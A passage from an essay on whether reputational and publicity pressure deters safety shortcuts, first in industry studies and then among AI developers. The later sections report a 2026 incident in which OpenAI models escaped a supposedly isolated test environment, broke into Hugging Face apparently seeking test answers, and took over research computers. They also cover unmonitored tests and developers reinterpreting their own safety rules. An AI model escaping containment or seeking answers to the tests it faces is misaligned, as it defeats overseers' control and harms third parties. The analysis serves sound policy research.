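| 1980–89 | −0.42% (not statistically significant) |
| 1990–99 | −0.66% |
| 2000–09 | −1.12% |

The trend held when she controlled for company size, profitability, industry and the type of environmental harm. She attributes the trend to stronger external pressure, including press coverage and shareholder campaigns.

But Flammer did not subtract legal costs, and an average fall of 0.65% is smaller than the falls that Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly could explain by legal costs alone. She herself counts regulation as part of the external pressure, noting that the number of US federal environmental laws and amendments rose from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 120 two decades later. Her opening example does not separate out legal costs either. BP's share price halved in the months after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, while Exxon's had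 dipped only briefly after its spill in 1989. But BP had spent about $22 billion on clean-up and compensation by 2012, so the fall in its share price does not show how many customers it lost.

Growing legal costs may not explain the whole trend, since Brady and colleagues found that penalties were shrinking relative to company values. However, they found smaller share-price falls in their later cases, whereas Flammer found larger ones. The samples differ, as hers includes harmful behaviour that was legal. On balance, Flammer shows convincingly that bad environmental news costs shareholders money, but not that the loss is reputational. The studies that separate reputational losses from legal costs find no reliable reputational loss.

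Flammer also found that shares fell less when a company had a stronger environmental record, perhaps because investors saw the event as an exception. This result rests on only 47 events, and regulators may also impose lower fines on companies with good records, which could explain the smaller losses. Other researchers she cites argue the reverse, because a company known for responsibility attracts more scrutiny and has higher expectations to meet. Either effect could apply to an AI developer that advertises its caution.

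*Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) reviews more than 100 event studies from four decades. Environmentally harmful events lowered share prices by about 2% on average, often only temporarily. The median drop was 0.6%, so a few disasters account for much of the average. The paper concludes that the penalty is far too small to discipline companies. It gives the example of Vale, a Brazilian mining company that had already been involved in a similar disaster before its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in 2019 and killed more than 250 people.

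### Customers who cannot leave

A cheated customer can take its business elsewhere only if it has another supplier to turn to. In *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) studied companies accused of defrauding their customer, the US military. Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and then government business, and their losses were related to how much of their revenue came from the government. Contractors in the top 100 lost almost none of either. The difference remained after they controlled for company size, the nature of the fraud and whether the company had offended before.

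One explanation is that the military can easily replace a supplier of boots but not a builder of submarines. Another is political influence, which the study's title emphasises. Contractors in the top 100 are probably both harder to replace and more influential, so the ranking cannot separate the two explanations. The distinction matters if a government wants to punish an AI developer, because a rival with an equally good model would make the developer replaceable but would not reduce its political influence.

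Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, looked at contracts instead of share prices. They followed 296 cases between 2000 and 2012 in which a whistleblower accused a company of defrauding the US government. The cases came from court filings, so they include allegations that were not newsworthy. The agencies kept buying as much from the accused companies, but replaced about 14% of those companies' cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the supplier bills its costs plus a profit margin, so it can gain by inflating the costs. The agencies cut their spending only after an investigation ended in a settlement, and then by about 15%.

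A customer may respond to bad news about a contractor by staying but switching to a fixed price. A fixed price is sensible protection against padded bills, but it would work badly for safety testing because the contractor keeps whatever it saves by running fewer tests. A developer that distrusted its testing contractor would do better to ask for full records of each test or to repeat some of the tests itself.

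The large and small military suppliers also have rough counterparts in AI. A small testing firm that earns most of its income from two or three developers resembles the unranked contractors, and could lose a great deal if one of those developers lost confidence in it. If thousands of companies have built a developer's model into their software, that developer is closer to the top 100, at least until a competitor's model can do the same work.

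### Safety shortcuts that hurt users and those that endanger others

Markets punish harm to customers more than harm to outsiders, which suggests that fear for its reputation should make an AI developer most careful about failures that would harm its own customers.

| Testing that a developer cuts short | Who is most likely to be hurt | Does a customer protect itself by leaving? |
| --- | --- | --- |
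| Accuracy of medical or legal answers | Users who rely on the answers | Yes |
| How an agent handles files and passwords | The business that runs the agent | Yes |
| Whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon | The public | Hardly |
| Whether a test environment is cut off from the internet | Companies the model might break into | Perhaps |

The weapons case is the closest to pollution, because the harm falls mostly on people other than the customer. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts gets equally good summaries whether or not the model would help a stranger grow a pathogen. The bank may even prefer a less cautious model, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Bank staff are also members of the public and could die in an epidemic, but the bank would barely reduce that risk by switching developers.

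Break-ins are harder to classify. An oil spill gives drivers no information about the quality of the petrol, but when a model breaks into a stranger's computer system during a test, customers learn something about how it might behave inside their own systems. A bank that planned to let an agent work on its network has a selfish reason to hesitate. Reputation could therefore do more to prevent this kind of harm than the pollution studies suggest, provided customers think the fault lies with the model. If they blame a badly configured test, as Anthropic did with its own incidents in 2026, they have less reason to worry about the product, though they might still wonder what else the developer had failed to check.

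Employees are a partial exception to the theory because they may resign over a danger to strangers, and losing researchers would hurt a developer that depends on a few hundred specialists. Employees of polluting companies have consciences too, and investors do not seem to have expected costly resignations there. But a refinery can probably replace its staff more easily than an AI laboratory can replace its best researchers, so the pollution studies may understate the pressure that employees can put on an AI developer.

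Fines and lawsuits can still turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the developer. In the pollution studies, legal costs account for most or all of the fall in share value, so without liability those companies would have lost much less.

### What AI companies' share prices can show

In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% in a day, or about $100 billion. The large fall fits the pattern because the error concerned product quality, which customers care about. But Microsoft had presented a rival search engine with a chatbot the day before, and investors were worried that Google was falling behind. An event study would attribute the whole fall to the wrong answer unless the researcher could separate the two pieces of news.

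Alphabet and Meta both disclosed security incidents involving their models in 2026, but two events are far too few to estimate reputational loss. In Flammer's sample, the two-day abnormal returns after harmful news had a standard deviation of 2.42 percentage points. If AI companies' returns vary as much, the average abnormal return over two events would have to be worse than about −3.4% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true average fall of 1.69%, the figure for allegations of pollution, would require about 16 independent events, and a fall of 0.65% would require about 110.

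Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising. If AI models made up a tenth of a company's value and a scandal destroyed a tenth of that, its shares would fall by 1%, which is an ordinary day's movement. The disclosures also weren't independent of each other. Once one developer has admitted that its model escaped during a test, investors may expect the same from its competitors and be less surprised by the next admission.

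Even the direction of the effect on the share price is uncertain. If a developer's model breaks into a well-defended company, investors may take this as evidence that the model is capable and bid the shares up, even if they expect some customers to leave. Another developer might also report a similar incident the same week, leaving customers with no obviously safer alternative. A flat share price after a disclosure therefore doesn't establish whether the developer's reputation suffered.

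Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. By 4 December they had traded for eleven days, too few to establish how they normally move with the market. The company disclosed its break-ins before the listing, so buyers already knew about them when they decided what the shares were worth. If the incidents lowered the share price, the effect can't be measured from the price alone, because there is no earlier market price to compare it with. Contract records like those Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used would be more informative, because a researcher could check whether customers who ran agents on their own networks cut their spending after the disclosures while other customers did not.

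## What publicity changes: evidence from workplaces, mines, restaurants and hospitals

Share prices show how investors react to a scandal, but not whether other firms take more care to avoid one. Better evidence comes from cases where a government began to publicise information about some firms but not others. The most informative of these cases concerns workplace safety.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

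The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules. In May 2009 OSHA's head office told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

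*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how the press releases affected other employers. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, and their neighbours are probably alike too. If employers near the first factory then commit fewer violations than employers near the second, the press release about the first is the likely reason. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it.

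The regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. If the extra releases caused that whole difference, each release prevented 0.40/0.24, or about 1.7 violations per inspection. The average was otherwise 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%. The effect was weaker over larger areas:

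| Workplaces in the same sector | Fewer violations per inspection | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the total number of violations that could have been prevented.

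Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft, also called *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), put the figure at 40 or more. Previous research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. A press release reduced violations at nearby workplaces by at least about twice as much, and an average of 20 inspections took place at workplaces near each publicised one, so a release was worth at least 2 × 20 inspections. The draft counted only workplaces within 5 km, and the published figure is probably higher because it covers a wider area. Press releases can't replace inspections, because each release reports what an inspector found.

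In the draft, Johnson also checked whether the result could be a coincidence by repeating the analysis with false cutoffs, at penalties where nothing changed, and found no effect. Employers in other sectors, who were less likely to read about the case or see themselves in it, didn't improve. Accidents fell as well as violations. Near workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff, there were 47% fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents over three years, although such accidents are rare and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

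This is strong evidence of deterrence, because most of these employers had not been in the news themselves but took more care after seeing what happened to others.

### Fear of the workers or fear of the inspector

Employers might have improved because the news reminded them that OSHA existed, rather than because they feared for their reputations. Johnson reasoned that employers worried about inspectors would fix the violations the press release described. Instead, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the violations in the press release were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by 15%. Some managers may therefore have treated the release as a hint about what inspectors were looking for.

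The evidence on trade unions supports the reputational explanation better. Johnson divided the workplaces by how common unions were in the surrounding county. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. He found much the same when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Inspectors can fine an employer in either kind of state, but workers who read about a dangerous plant can demand more only if they have some bargaining power.

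This evidence is indirect, because Johnson did not observe workers resigning or asking for higher pay, and heavily unionised counties differ from others in many ways. Customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also quotes Johnson as saying that company lawyers told a former OSHA director their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

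Workers are unusual because they both bear the risk and do business with the firm. Johnson's result therefore fits the pattern in the share-price studies, and we can't infer from it whether employers would have responded to a press release about danger to people living near the workplace.

### Mines and the value of a prominent place

OSHA's press releases gave most readers new information, whereas a change in American mining law made already public information easier to notice. Since 2000 the Mine Safety and Health Administration has published inspection results on its website, usually within a day. In 2010, after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of these owners also had to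 file a separate notice within four business days.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners were under the new rule with mines whose owners were not. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at mines under the rule, and injuries by 13% more. The improvement in safety reduced output per hour of work at coal mines under the rule, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

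Public anger over the explosion might have put more pressure on large, well-known owners even without the new rule. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier safety law, which followed similar disasters in 2006 and applied to every mine. Registered and unregistered owners responded to that law in the same way. Minor citations did not rise under the new rule, as might be expected if inspectors had gone easier on registered owners by recording serious violations as minor ones.

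The facts were already online, but few people visited the website, which ranked about 54,500th in the United States, and an outsider had to work out which company owned which mine and add up the records. The financial reports linked the mines to their owners and added up the records. Shares fell by 0.41% on average after a company disclosed a notice of imminent danger in these reports, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Both reactions were larger than when the same kind of citation appeared only on the website.

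So publishing a fact does not guarantee that the people who could punish a firm will notice it. In the inequality for when a shortcut benefits a developer, d has to be the chance that these people learn of the shortcut. A developer that mentions a shortened test deep inside a system card has disclosed it, but d may still be close to zero.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed health benefit

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county responded within weeks by ordering restaurants to display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, which for most was an A, B or C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had rarely seen the results.

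Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B, which gave them a reason to clean their kitchens. Scores might also have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors couldn't influence. These fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

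Officials and commentators cited that last result in 61% of the debates over restaurant grading identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). The paper found that the result did not hold up when more years of data were included. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before the cards arrived, so illness there was already falling from a peak. The original method showed the same apparent effect in other southern counties, although none of them had changed its grading. Los Angeles showed no improvement relative to those counties.

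In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defend the comparison with the rest of the state but accept that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too. Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it. But in the working-paper version of the critique, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that the better methods might miss even a substantial effect. The cards may have prevented some illness, but the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

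The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners seem to have used the grades and restaurants seem to have worked to get better ones, but nobody has shown convincingly that fewer people fell ill. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A had risen from 58% to 83% by 2003. Cleaner kitchens, more generous inspectors or both could explain the rise.

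Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Their hygiene scores improved almost as much as those of restaurants that had to display them. One explanation from economic theory is that the cleanest restaurants will show their grades, diners will assume that a restaurant without a card did worse, and so the next cleanest will show theirs too, until only the worst do not. But this works only if diners can trust the grades and showing them costs nothing. The restaurants may also have improved because they expected the rule to apply to them soon.

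### Surgeons who turned patients away

A heart surgeon can improve a published death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992, when Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things in a patient that the data didn't capture.

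Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill patients, of whom 10% die. The surgeon's expected death rate is 2.8%, and it falls to 1% if the surgeon replaces the very ill patients with routine ones. If 15% of the very ill patients die without surgery, three of them are expected to die instead of two, but none of those deaths count against the surgeon. Adjusting death rates for how ill patients are would fully remove the benefit of turning them away only if the adjustment were perfect.

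Earlier researchers had found that deaths among bypass patients fell after New York's report cards came out. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, confirmed the fall but suspected that surgeons were choosing their patients. So they also followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on could not change who was in that group. The study covered 1987 to 1994 and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states.

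After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% on measures of earlier hospital care. Heart-attack patients as a whole were not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. The patients who had been in hospital did worse:

| Sicker heart-attack patients, within a year | Usual rate | Increase after report cards |
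| --- | --- | --- |
| Back in hospital with heart failure | 9.4% | about 2.3 percentage points |
| Back in hospital with another heart attack | 5.5% | about 0.5 percentage points |

Hospital spending rose by about 4% per patient, and the healthier patients gained little from their extra operations. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They cited a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

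One useful effect of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers at most four years of publicity, and weak surgeons might have improved or left the profession over a longer period. But judged only by the published death rates, the policy would have looked like a success from the start.

### What the public can learn about AI safety testing

In all of these cases a public body collected the facts, and the firms couldn't opt out. The law requires inspectors to visit an underground mine at least four times a year. AI developers mostly test their own models and, as DeepSeek showed, can leave safety tests out of a system card altogether.

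Outside testing only partly narrows this gap. When a government institute or a firm such as Apollo tests a model, it learns a good deal about the model but may learn little about how carefully the developer ran its own tests. To expose shortcuts, an inspector of AI testing would need to ask how many days the testers had, which planned tests the company dropped and when someone last checked that a test environment was sealed.

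OSHA's press releases also named the employer, and the mining rule linked each mine to its owner. A public list of testing contractors, like the supplier lists that some clothing brands publish, would likewise identify the evaluators that system cards don't name.

Readers must also be able to understand the information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A plain warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second. System cards have no common grade, so unless customers use a scorecard compiled by an outside group, they have to compare different tests described in different ways.

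A single grade for AI safety would be easy to read, as the surgeons' death rates were, and would help ordinary users more than detailed test records. But it would also give developers more reason to improve the grade instead of reducing the risk. The mining records were more complicated and still worked because professional investors read them. Large business customers could use detailed AI test records the same way if they employed people who understood them.

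Finally, publicity works only if someone can act on it. AI researchers have bargaining power even without a union, but a researcher who objects to a rushed test of a model's biological-weapons risk is mostly protecting strangers, unlike a factory worker who demands a guard rail for her own safety. Business customers also take longer to switch than diners, who can choose another restaurant the same evening.

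### When a developer would rather not look

Publicity can discourage a developer from testing if developers are penalized mainly for reporting flaws honestly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A test would certainly find the flaw, and the developer has promised to publish the results. The developer would fix the flaw before release, but it expects to lose $5 million in business because of the news. Without the test, there is a 10% chance that outsiders discover the flaw after release and trace it to the developer, which would then lose $60 million.

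The developer's expected loss is $1 million with the test (0.2 × $5 million) and $1.2 million without it (0.2 × 0.1 × $60 million). Concern for its reputation therefore makes the test worth only $200,000 to the developer, so it will skip the test if it costs more than that.

| Change to the example | Most the developer would pay for the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | $200,000 |
| An honest report costs $10 million | Nothing: it would skip even a free test |
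| Outsiders find 25% of flaws | $2 million |
| Customers forgive flaws that the developer reports and fixes | $1.2 million |

More press coverage of flaws could therefore make testing worse. If newspapers treat every published flaw as a scandal but rarely uncover hidden ones, the developer that looks hardest gets the worst coverage. Publicity encourages care when outsiders are likely to find what the developer missed, or when customers judge a developer less harshly for a flaw it found and fixed than for one it overlooked. Restaurants don't have this incentive to avoid looking for problems, because an inspector will check the kitchen anyway.

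A developer can also improve its results on tests for dangerous abilities by doing less work, whereas heart surgeons had to find healthier patients to improve their figures. These tests are reassuring when the model fails at the task, and it is more likely to fail if the testers have little time or skill. A rushed test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack may therefore produce a more reassuring system card than a thorough one, even if everything in the card is true.

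Surgeons could improve their figures by choosing their patients, so Dranove and colleagues counted everyone with a heart attack. A developer could offer a similar check by publishing its list of planned tests, and the time set aside for each, before it runs them. Readers of the system card could then see which tests were missing or cut short. An outsider would still have to confirm that the developer spent the time it reported and that the list was demanding enough.

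## How AI developers have behaved under public scrutiny

Researchers can't repeat Johnson's workplace study on AI developers, because no government publicises safety lapses at some developers but not others. The evidence consists of a handful of cases in which outsiders learned that a developer had done less than it promised, or less than seemed prudent.

With so few cases, it helps to state a hypothesis before looking at them. One candidate is that exposure makes a developer undo a shortcut if the repair is easy, but not if the repair would set it back against its rivals. Once a shortcut is public, d and a are both 1, and the developer weighs the business it will lose by continuing against what it would give up to fix the problem. If the hypothesis is correct, developers usually value that business less than a few weeks' lead. Evidence against it would include a developer making a repair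 that set it back after exposure, or publicly continuing to take a shortcut that was easy to undo.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's handling of safety, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. The requirement made safety shortcuts harder to detect, because former employees are among the few people who know how carefully a developer tests its models.

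Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman and other executives. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI made these changes by letter, without delaying any model.

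No regulator had publicly intervened yet, so this is one of the clearer examples of a developer responding to publicity. But the clauses threatened OpenAI's own staff, who had a selfish reason to object and could leave for a competitor. OpenAI's quick retreat therefore fits the share-price studies, but we can't infer from it how a developer would respond if only strangers were at risk.

### Shorter tests and a late report

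In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Outsiders couldn't check whether this was true because the company doesn't publish how long each test takes.

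OpenAI released its next model, o3, within a week of the article and did not announce a return to longer tests. The same week, it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, which it calls a model card, although it had promised governments that it would report on the safety of its major models. It said that it had tested the model, that the release was experimental, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. After critical press coverage, it published a short card in mid-April, about two months before general availability. Google had apparently already done the tests and only had to write them up. OpenAI would have had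 to launch later to restore its longer tests and didn't do so, which fits the hypothesis, as does Google's response.

The criticism does not seem to have changed Google's behavior for long. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Google's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a material gain in performance. When the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies, asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

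### Rules that developers interpret for themselves

Gallagher also gives two examples of a developer answering criticism by arguing about what its own rule meant. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a policy against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later Grok model scored 49%, which could mean that xAI had made the model more honest or that the company had aimed for the threshold.

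In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on its own against instructions. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

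A developer caught taking a safety shortcut can repair it, accept the criticism or, if it wrote the rule in question, reinterpret the rule. The hypothesis assumes only the first two responses. Reinterpreting the rule is usually easier than repairing the shortcut, and it leaves the public with a dispute about wording that few customers will read the rule to settle.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

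In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to holding back a model's development or release if the model reached a listed level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy that dropped this commitment. The company now publishes goals for its safety work, reports on its models' risks, and recommendations for the whole industry.

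Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers once the models reached the next levels of ability. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

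He argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would not have made the world safer, because some companies close behind would have treated it as an opportunity. He also doubts that it would have alarmed governments. He expects that developers will be unable for a long time to show either that their models are safe or that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

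Karnofsky's other main reason concerns the honesty of the tests. Anthropic knew it would have to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models hadn't crossed one, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A developer that loses business by reporting a flaw has the same incentive not to find one, but in Anthropic's case the penalty came from its own promise.

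Anthropic announced the policy change itself. Replying to Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the change a broken promise on which people had based career decisions, and another recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. In another reply, a reader pointed to his financial interest in the company through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei.

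Anthropic did not restore the promise after the reaction, and in July outside reviewers were still urging it to do so. The hypothesis predicts this, because restoring the promise would have required a larger sacrifice than any other repair in these cases. But if Karnofsky is right that one company pausing alone would do no good, Anthropic had reason to refuse even if it put safety first, so the case is weak evidence that competition overrode the company's concern for its reputation.

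### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off safeguards that restrain its public models and ran the tests in an environment it believed was isolated from the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were responsible. Because the FBI already knew about the intrusion, OpenAI may have expected investigators to identify the company anyway.

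There is evidence that this was partly a mistake. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, and the models escaped through unknown flaws. But the company had also built a system to monitor what models write as they reason, and didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams had noticed a model using internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what that meant. OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), describes several such missed warnings.

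The best evidence of a deliberate shortcut comes from a New York Times report that the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the incident, two employees e-mailed senior executives that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, though the employees spoke anonymously. If the account is accurate, OpenAI knowingly accepted less monitoring to save time, which is a safety shortcut even though no one wanted the break-in.

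### An expensive repair

In its first statement, OpenAI said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". Its later post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also made monitoring compulsory for a much wider range of training and tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power a developer saves by leaving it off.

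The large run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), more than five weeks after the company disclosed its role. The release of its next model, Astra, was also delayed by some weeks, though Astra had no part in the break-in. A spokesperson quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, attributed the delay to the general pause after Hugging Face and to extra work to make the launch safe. That work followed from a separate finding on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be able to hack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

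Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests after disclosing break-ins by its models on 30 July, but said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore gave up some time while a close rival carried on, which should not happen if the hypothesis is right.

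In September OpenAI told other organisations, more than 100 of them according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian account based on The Guardian's reporting, that its models might have interfered with their systems too. Soon afterwards OpenAI postponed a next-generation model because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, and suspended training of its most advanced models.

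The hypothesis now looks like this against the main cases:

| Exposed conduct | Cost of a repair | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silencing former staff (OpenAI, 2024) | Almost nothing | Dropped the threat within a week |
| Tests cut to days (OpenAI, 2025) | Weeks before each launch | Defended the shorter tests |
| Missing model card (Google, 2025) | Some writing | Published it about three weeks late |
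| Breaking its own honesty limit (xAI, 2025) | Withdrawing a product | Said the limit didn't apply |
| Dropping the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026) | Possibly years | Kept the new policy |
| Unmonitored tests (OpenAI, 2026) | Weeks of training, plus computing power | Made the repair |

Five of the six cases fit the hypothesis, but they are weak support because journalists and campaigners chose them and the price of a repair is partly guesswork. The sixth shows that the hypothesis is too strong as it stands. Karnofsky had similarly predicted in February that no leading developer would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later OpenAI slowed Astra under its framework, although he may not consider a few weeks significant.

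The break-in differed from the other cases in several ways that could explain the repair. It had a named victim and had already happened, whereas a shortened test only raises the chance of harm. Anthropic and Meta were dealing with break-ins of their own, so OpenAI probably had less to lose. The models had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research computers, which gave the company a reason to stop and fix the models even if the public had never heard about it. Some of the repair may therefore have had nothing to do with reputation.

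### Was it fear of the law?

Another possibility is that OpenAI was responding to governments. The order of events in 2026 helps to test this:

| Date | OpenAI | Governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | | 42 states subpoena OpenAI over its treatment of users |
| 21 July | Discloses its role and reports tighter controls | |
| 3 August | | 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 7 August | Slows Astra and informs the White House | |
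| 18 August | Describes the training pause | |
| 24 August | | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | |
| October | | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic |

The letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and demanded that it stop all tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls two weeks earlier, so the letter can't have caused those first changes. The subpoena announced by the Alabama Attorney General (2026) didn't stop the company from restarting its largest training run four days later. OpenAI also kept testing Astra's hacking ability during August, under stricter controls.

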